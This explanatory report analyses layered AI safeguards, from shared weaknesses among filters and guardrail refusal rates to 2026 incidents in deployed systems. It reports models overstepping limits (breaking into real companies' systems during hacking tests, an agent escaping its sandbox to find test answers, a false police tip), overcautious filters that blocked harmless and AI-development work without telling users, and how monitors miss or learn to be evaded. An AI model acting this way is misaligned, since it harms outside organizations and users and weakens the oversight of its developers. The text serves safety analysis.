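| Might the method fail if... | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Internal editing |
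|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| developers will not pay much for safety? | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| abilities grow very far or very suddenly? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| the model learns early to fake good behavior? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| training on one narrow bad task spoils behavior in general? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
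| judging work is about as hard as doing it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three methods need few resources and are easy to combine, but any condition that might make human feedback fail might also make the other two fail. Debate and internal editing make a better pair, because the last weakness is the only one they clearly share. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

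The remaining two methods are Scientist AI, a proposed system that answers questions without pursuing goals, and iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve. Dung and Mai thought these had the fewest weaknesses but might cost too much for companies to adopt. Their table and text are inconsistent on some details. For example, they list iterated amplification in the table as having no problems with deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

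Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it contains no measured failure rates. Two methods may both be vulnerable to deception but fail on different occasions. The number of shared weaknesses also depends on how Dung and Mai divided up the list. Even if they are right, shared weaknesses would raise the total risk only if developers released a more dangerous model because they expected several layers to fail independently.

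### Three filters and two kinds of error

Filters have the same problem, and it is easier to quantify for them. Suppose a company uses three filters and blocks a request if any of them flags it. Each filter misses 10 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Filters | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
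|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | About 10,000 |
| Three, with all errors independent | 1 | About 30,000 |
| Three, if 5 percent of harmful requests fool them all | 50 | About 30,000 |

As with backup equipment, the shared weakness limits the improvement, so misses stay near 5 percent instead of falling to 0.1 percent. Wrongful blocks rise to about 3 percent in both cases because the example assumes the filters make those mistakes independently. If they all blocked the same harmless requests, the rate would stay at 1 percent.

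When the filters share a weakness, the third blocks far more harmless requests for each harmful one it catches than the second does. The second filter catches about 47 more harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 9,900 harmless ones, or roughly 200 for each harmful request caught. The third catches only two or three more and wrongly blocks another 9,800, or nearly 4,000 for each one caught.

### Do different checks miss different things?

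In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks on AI agents missed the same harmful actions. The tests used 1,119 written examples, including 560 actions that a check should have blocked and 379 it should have allowed. One check was a list of 174 rules for detecting dangerous patterns in the text, and the others were AI models acting as judges.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. Both judges missed 5.2 percent of the actions, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their errors had been independent. Adding the second judge therefore halved the misses instead of cutting them by about nine-tenths. Using judges from different companies helped little.

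Pairing one of these judges with the rules worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent of the dangerous actions, but the pair missed only 1.3 percent, about what would be expected if their errors were independent. Yang did not claim to have proved that they were, and the advantage was smaller on examples from another research team. The tests did not include an attacker trying to get around the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that none of them matched.

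The rules also missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions in a set of examples about cloud computing and similar work, which they covered poorly. Adding rules for cloud computing reduced their overall misses by a fifth. A company that tested the rules alone would have seen a clear improvement, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

The two judges raised false alarms on 18 and 16 of the 379 harmless actions. An agent that had to stop whenever either judge objected would have stopped wrongly on 18 to 34 of them, or 5 to 9 percent, depending on how many of the false alarms overlapped.

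Human review can change the results too. Another judge passed 47 of the dangerous actions to a person instead of blocking or allowing them. It missed 1.4 percent of dangerous actions if a person is available to stop those 47, and 9.8 percent if nobody is.

### Seven safeguards on one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of seven safeguards on two older open models. One was a guard model, an AI model trained to recognize harmful requests and answers. The table gives their main results for the model with weaker safety training. The harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than the table shows.

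| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against this kind of attack. The other six safeguards more than tripled the refusals of harmless prompts, while successful attacks fell only slightly, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

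The full stack also refused more harmless prompts than the separate tests of its safeguards suggested. Tested alone, the safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts between them, so Alotaibi and Ahmed could have expected the full stack to refuse the same 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which alters what the others check. This is a measured example of what Perrow meant by interactive complexity, although it led to unhelpful answers rather than a disaster.

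The case for layers was stronger with a second kind of attack. The guard model barely helped, letting 19 percent of attacks succeed, compared with 22 percent without any safeguard. A standing instruction that encouraged the model to refuse cut the success rate to 7 percent, although it had made no difference to the first kind of attack. A developer who had kept only the best safeguard from the first test would therefore have been poorly protected in the second. But the instruction also made the model refuse 39 percent of the harmless prompts.

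One safeguard may have helped attackers. It made several altered copies of each prompt and chose an answer by majority vote. This reduced successful attacks on the first model, but on the second model, attacks tailored to the safeguard succeeded on 53 of 100 prompts with it and 42 without it. That difference could be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that the safeguard raised the risk.

### The cost in refusals, delay and computing

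Good filters can disrupt ordinary requests much less. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters for Anthropic's Claude models that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and needed 23.7 percent more computing. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05 percent of real requests. Its developers reported that it needed 3.5 percent as much extra computing as the previous generation and was the hardest to defeat of the systems they compared.

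The later version uses two filters in sequence and refuses a request only if both flag it. A first check that takes little compute flags about 5.5 percent of requests, and a more careful filter examines only those. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged requests is refused. Requiring two checks to agree reduces wrongful blocks, as it does with detectors in a plant, but a harmful request that the first check misses never reaches the second. The design therefore works best if the first check is very sensitive.

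A filter can do much worse on an unfamiliar subject. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a filter not tuned for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions containing sensitive terms. Some were questions about what the law prohibits, which people may ask because they want to obey it.

The delay that filters add also varies widely. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that most filters added little delay or expense. But in one test reported in *NeuroFilter* (2026), filters on an agent's inputs and outputs added an average of 2.8 seconds per query. At that rate, 100 checks in a row would delay an agent by nearly five minutes. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) explains that part of the delay occurs because a filter cannot finish judging an answer until the model has finished writing it. For such reasons, *SoK* (2025), a review of guardrail research, recommends measuring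 protection, efficiency and usefulness together.

Companies sometimes accept more false positives when they release a powerful model. Anthropic told developers that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, were "deliberately conservative" and would sometimes block harmless technical work. The company sends many blocked requests to a less capable model, so users whose harmless requests are blocked often get a weaker answer instead of no answer.

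Users can judge such an answer only if they know a safeguard was involved. According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5 at first limited its help with developing advanced AI models and did not tell users. Anthropic later made those limits visible and apologized. The filters also interfered with independent testing, which is another safeguard. The Batch's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

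### AI as a check on people

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an imperfect AI check can still make human work much safer. If a laboratory worker notices 80 percent of hazards, an AI assistant notices 70 percent, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 6 percent. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent.

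The calculation assumes that the worker stays just as careful with the assistant as without it. But, as with pairs of human checkers, the worker's own detection rate would have to fall a long way, from 80 percent to below about 33 percent, to cancel the benefit. Shared blind spots are a greater danger, especially if the worker also trusts the assistant's wrong answers, because the pair can then do worse than the worker alone. Radpour called this kind of deference the most dangerous case.

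Radpour also treats a false alarm as a mere inconvenience and a missed hazard as a catastrophe. That is reasonable for a single alarm, but research on alarm fatigue suggests that many false alarms can cause people to miss real ones. An AI assistant that warned about everything would flag every hazard, but people would soon start ignoring its warnings.

### When the guardrail fails

A guardrail that checks every action can stop an agent's work even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Suppose it blocks one in 1,000 harmless actions. An agent that needs 100 actions to finish a task would be wrongly blocked at least once in nearly 10 percent of its tasks. If many agents depend on the same guardrail, a single breakdown can stop them all, a common-cause failure like the CrowdStrike outage.

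Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that attackers can exploit guardrails to deny legitimate users the service they depend on.

Losing a service harms availability, but it is often only a nuisance, as when a guardrail blocks a request for a dinner recipe. It also harms safety when the service was protecting someone or when the interruption leaves something in a dangerous state. For example, a guardrail might block an AI system from warning a hospital about a dangerous combination of medicines, or it might stop an agent that switched off a database's backups during a repair from switching them on again.

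A guardrail that makes a system less available can also make it less safe because of how people react. If it keeps interrupting urgent work, the most conscientious employees may disable it or switch to a tool without one, as in Norman's "Dedicated Worker problem".

Designers face the same trade-off when a guardrail does not answer in time. Zhou and colleagues point out that allowing the action can bypass the safety check, while blocking it denies service to legitimate users. Designers can set different rules for different actions. While the guardrail is down, an agent could continue to read public web pages but not delete files or send money. The half-finished database repair is harder because stopping and continuing could both do damage, so someone who understands the repair should decide.

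## Reports from deployed AI systems: safety tests, approvals and release decisions

Experiments can measure how many harmful requests a filter blocks, but they can't measure how a company behaves once it trusts the filter or how a safety test affects people outside the laboratory. Most of the evidence on those effects comes from AI developers' reports about their own mistakes. In 2026 several developers disclosed that tests meant to show how dangerous a model was had harmed outside organizations.

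### Hacking tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers, so they know what safeguards it needs. In a capture-the-flag test, the model must find secret information on a simulated network. Developers often turn off the filters that would block hacking, so they can measure what the model can do without them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

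In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the tests. The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, although the models had been told in their instructions that the machines had none.

The models behaved differently once they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but kept attacking and reached a database of customer or business records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

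In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed. Staff found it while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation group. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after trying and failing to abandon its task. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other incident as serious.

Meta had a similar accident. Gold reported for CNN, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta's Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. An outside tester gives a developer a second opinion, but the tester's mistakes can affect all the developers who hire it, which is a common-cause failure.

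In another case, isolation failed in a different way. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an OpenAI agent used a previously unknown flaw in its test environment to reach the internet. Over five days it broke into several outside computers and then into Hugging Face, an AI software company, apparently to find the answers to the test. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

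### The test, the isolation or the model?

The tests caused these accidents in the sense relevant to the first of the three claims, because without them nobody would have told the models to attack anything. But as at Chernobyl, most of the tests might have been harmless if they had gone as planned. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the machines had been cut off from the internet.

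The faulty isolation failed to stop an accident, which is different from causing one. But trusting it did some harm. The instructions said the models had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat every real system they found as part of the exercise. The pilots at Volk Field made the opposite mistake in 1962, when they took a false alarm for a real war because drills had been banned.

The models' conduct also mattered, since the research model stopped. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. In September it withdrew that judgment, which had relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It then attributed the incidents to both biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that its surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

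Experiments on the Mythos 5 incident support the revised view. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited the evidence it saw. When the model saw signs that the internet was real, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead in about 45 percent of runs, the same as before. Only telling the model outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet reliably kept it from uploading the package by its original route.

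Better instructions might have prevented the incidents, because nobody had told the models which systems they were allowed to attack. In further reruns, a reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of cases when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. The original run had almost 1,900 actions, so a warning at the beginning might have kept the model from starting the attack, but probably would not have reliably stopped one already under way.

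### What the tests revealed and what changed

The harm was rare relative to the amount of testing. The first three incidents Anthropic found involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those it searched. But the companies whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part. The two Anthropic had reached by its July report had not noticed the break-ins, so other developers may have had similar accidents that nobody has found.

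The incidents also had the benefit of exposing reckless behavior that Anthropic's other pre-release checks had missed, although the company could have learned much of this without harming anyone. It later simulated the Mythos 5 incident and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the result may not predict how they would behave on the real internet.

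The useful comparison is therefore between testing on properly isolated machines and on badly isolated ones, not between testing and no testing. NORAD reached the same conclusion after 1979 and moved its tests to a separate center.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that can block an action, end the task and alert a person. Outside testers must now meet security requirements before they run unreleased models without filters. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company reassigned some teams to security work until they had met set criteria. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

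Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. The new live monitors caught this kind of behavior reliably, and the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Separate monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. They were supposed to check the model's judgment but repeated its mistake.

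### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes much less serious incidents, in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company judged that these incidents had minimal effects.

In one reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms.

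The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. An ordinary spam filter limited the harm, though no one had planned for false tips from an AI model.

The exercise caused the false tip, but it is weaker evidence about safety tests because it seems to have been about how models use websites rather than how dangerous they are. The gap in the instructions was also a cause. A list of forbidden actions protects only against the actions its authors thought of. A rule against sending anything to a real website would have covered the false tip.

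| Case | Isolation from the internet | The model's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Missing by mistake | Broke into real systems; one model stopped by itself |
| Meta's hacking test | Missing by mistake | Exploited a weakness in another company's systems |
| OpenAI's hacking test | Present, but the agent broke out | Broke into several outside computers |
| UK institute's hacking test | Left out on purpose | Took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs |
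| Police tip | None, since the task used live webpages | Submitted false information |

After these cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitors would catch such behavior. This removes the hazard but makes the tests less realistic. A model that behaves well on an imitation of the internet may behave differently on the real one.

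### How often people approve an agent's requests

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests.

The 93 percent approval rate suggests approval fatigue, the counterpart of alarm fatigue, but does not prove it. If 93 percent of requests are harmless and users refuse the rest, they are making no mistakes. If they decide without reading the requests, they will also approve about 93 percent of the harmful ones. To tell the difference, researchers would have to mix in requests they know to be harmful and count how many users refuse them, much as researchers planted errors in the doses that nurses checked.

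Developers have tried to reduce the number of permission requests, for example by confining the agent to certain files and websites, where it can work without asking. Anthropic said in 2025 that this had cut requests in its own use by 84 percent. If one request in 1,000 had been harmful and all the removed ones were harmless, one in 160 would now be harmful, and people would have more reason to read them.

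Nobody seems to have shown directly that people read approval requests more carefully when they see fewer of them. Suppose users catch 20 percent of the harmful actions they are shown when they see every request, and 60 percent when they see only a few. Showing them fewer requests would then help as long as less than two-thirds of the harmful actions went ahead without being shown to them. This calculation requires both catch rates, which can't be worked out from the number of requests removed.

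The nearest evidence comes from another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they weren't watching more closely.

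Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which another model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that seem dangerous. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that auto mode became the default in mid-August 2026. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of a small set of actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier is far better than a person who approves nearly everything, but perhaps not better than one who reads every request. Auto mode would have blocked two of the three main hacking incidents.

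### When a security tool lets the attacker in

The only known further damage from Mythos 5's malicious package came through a safeguard, the scanning of new packages for malicious code. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolation to check them. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials during this check, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

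The break-in would not have happened without the scanner, so the incident passes the causation test. However, the other 14 scanners apparently installed the package without leaking anything, and the repository's own security systems removed the package within about an hour. The mistake was letting a scanner that runs suspicious code reach anything valuable.

In March 2026, attackers added credential-stealing code to Trivy, a free tool that checks software for known weaknesses. Its developer, Aqua Security, confirmed the attack. Days after the attack, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that companies use to connect their software to AI models. LiteLLM's developers said they believed the attackers had got in through Trivy, which the project used for security scanning.

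If they are right, the scanner caused the compromise of the program it was supposed to protect. This was possible because it ran in the same place as the credentials for publishing new versions. CrowdStrike's software had a comparable position inside Windows. Neither case shows that scanning does more harm than good, but the damage in both could have been smaller if the scanner had lacked access to credentials it did not need.

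### Safeguards as grounds for release

Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too powerful to release widely. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Fable 5's filters cover subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, according to Fortune.

This can look like overcompensation. If Anthropic would have kept the model restricted had there been no filters, any harm that gets past them is induced risk. The filters made an existing product safer, but they also gave the company a reason to offer a more dangerous one to far more people.

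The same decision can also be described as the intended use of a safeguard. Brakes let people drive faster, and few would call that a misuse. A general release also has benefits, such as helping programmers find flaws in their own software. The decision differs from the Challenger launch because Anthropic designed its filters for this purpose and could test them beforehand, whereas Thiokol's managers relied on a second ring in conditions where it had not been shown to work.

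Which description fits better depends on how much the filters block and how much the release increases attempts at misuse. If the filters block 99 percent of harmful requests, attempts would have to grow 100-fold to cancel the benefit, compared with 20-fold if they block 95 percent. Moving from a few selected organizations to the general public could easily increase attempts by more than that. But some attackers could get the same help from other models, so that part of the harm would have happened anyway.

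The calculation also holds only if the filters are on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case where they were not. The case shows that a company can have a good filter and still be wrong about where it is running, an error that tests of the filter itself would not reveal. The 133 million figure counts conversations rather than attempts to build weapons, so it is not evidence that anyone came to harm.

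Companies can also change their safety standards. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and the company says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but if a company loosens a threshold as its models approach it, the threshold no longer limits what the company releases.

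### METR's reviews

Anthropic's filters mainly address misuse by people. A model might also cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that this risk was low. Its argument combined several claims, including that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from their known faults was low, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from some unknown faults.

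Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

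METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company was checking it.

If AI systems have been safe so far mostly because their abilities are limited, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Each more capable model removes some of that protection, so safety depends more on the same safeguards. Confidence based on the earlier record would then be misplaced, even if every safeguard performed as well as before.

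The safeguards may also weaken one another. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi, lists several failures that Anthropic disclosed. In one, the company exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach models to hide their reasoning from monitors.

In November, METR published a second review, with much more access to private data than before, on the risk that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A late warning can do harm if the company is waiting for it before taking stronger precautions.
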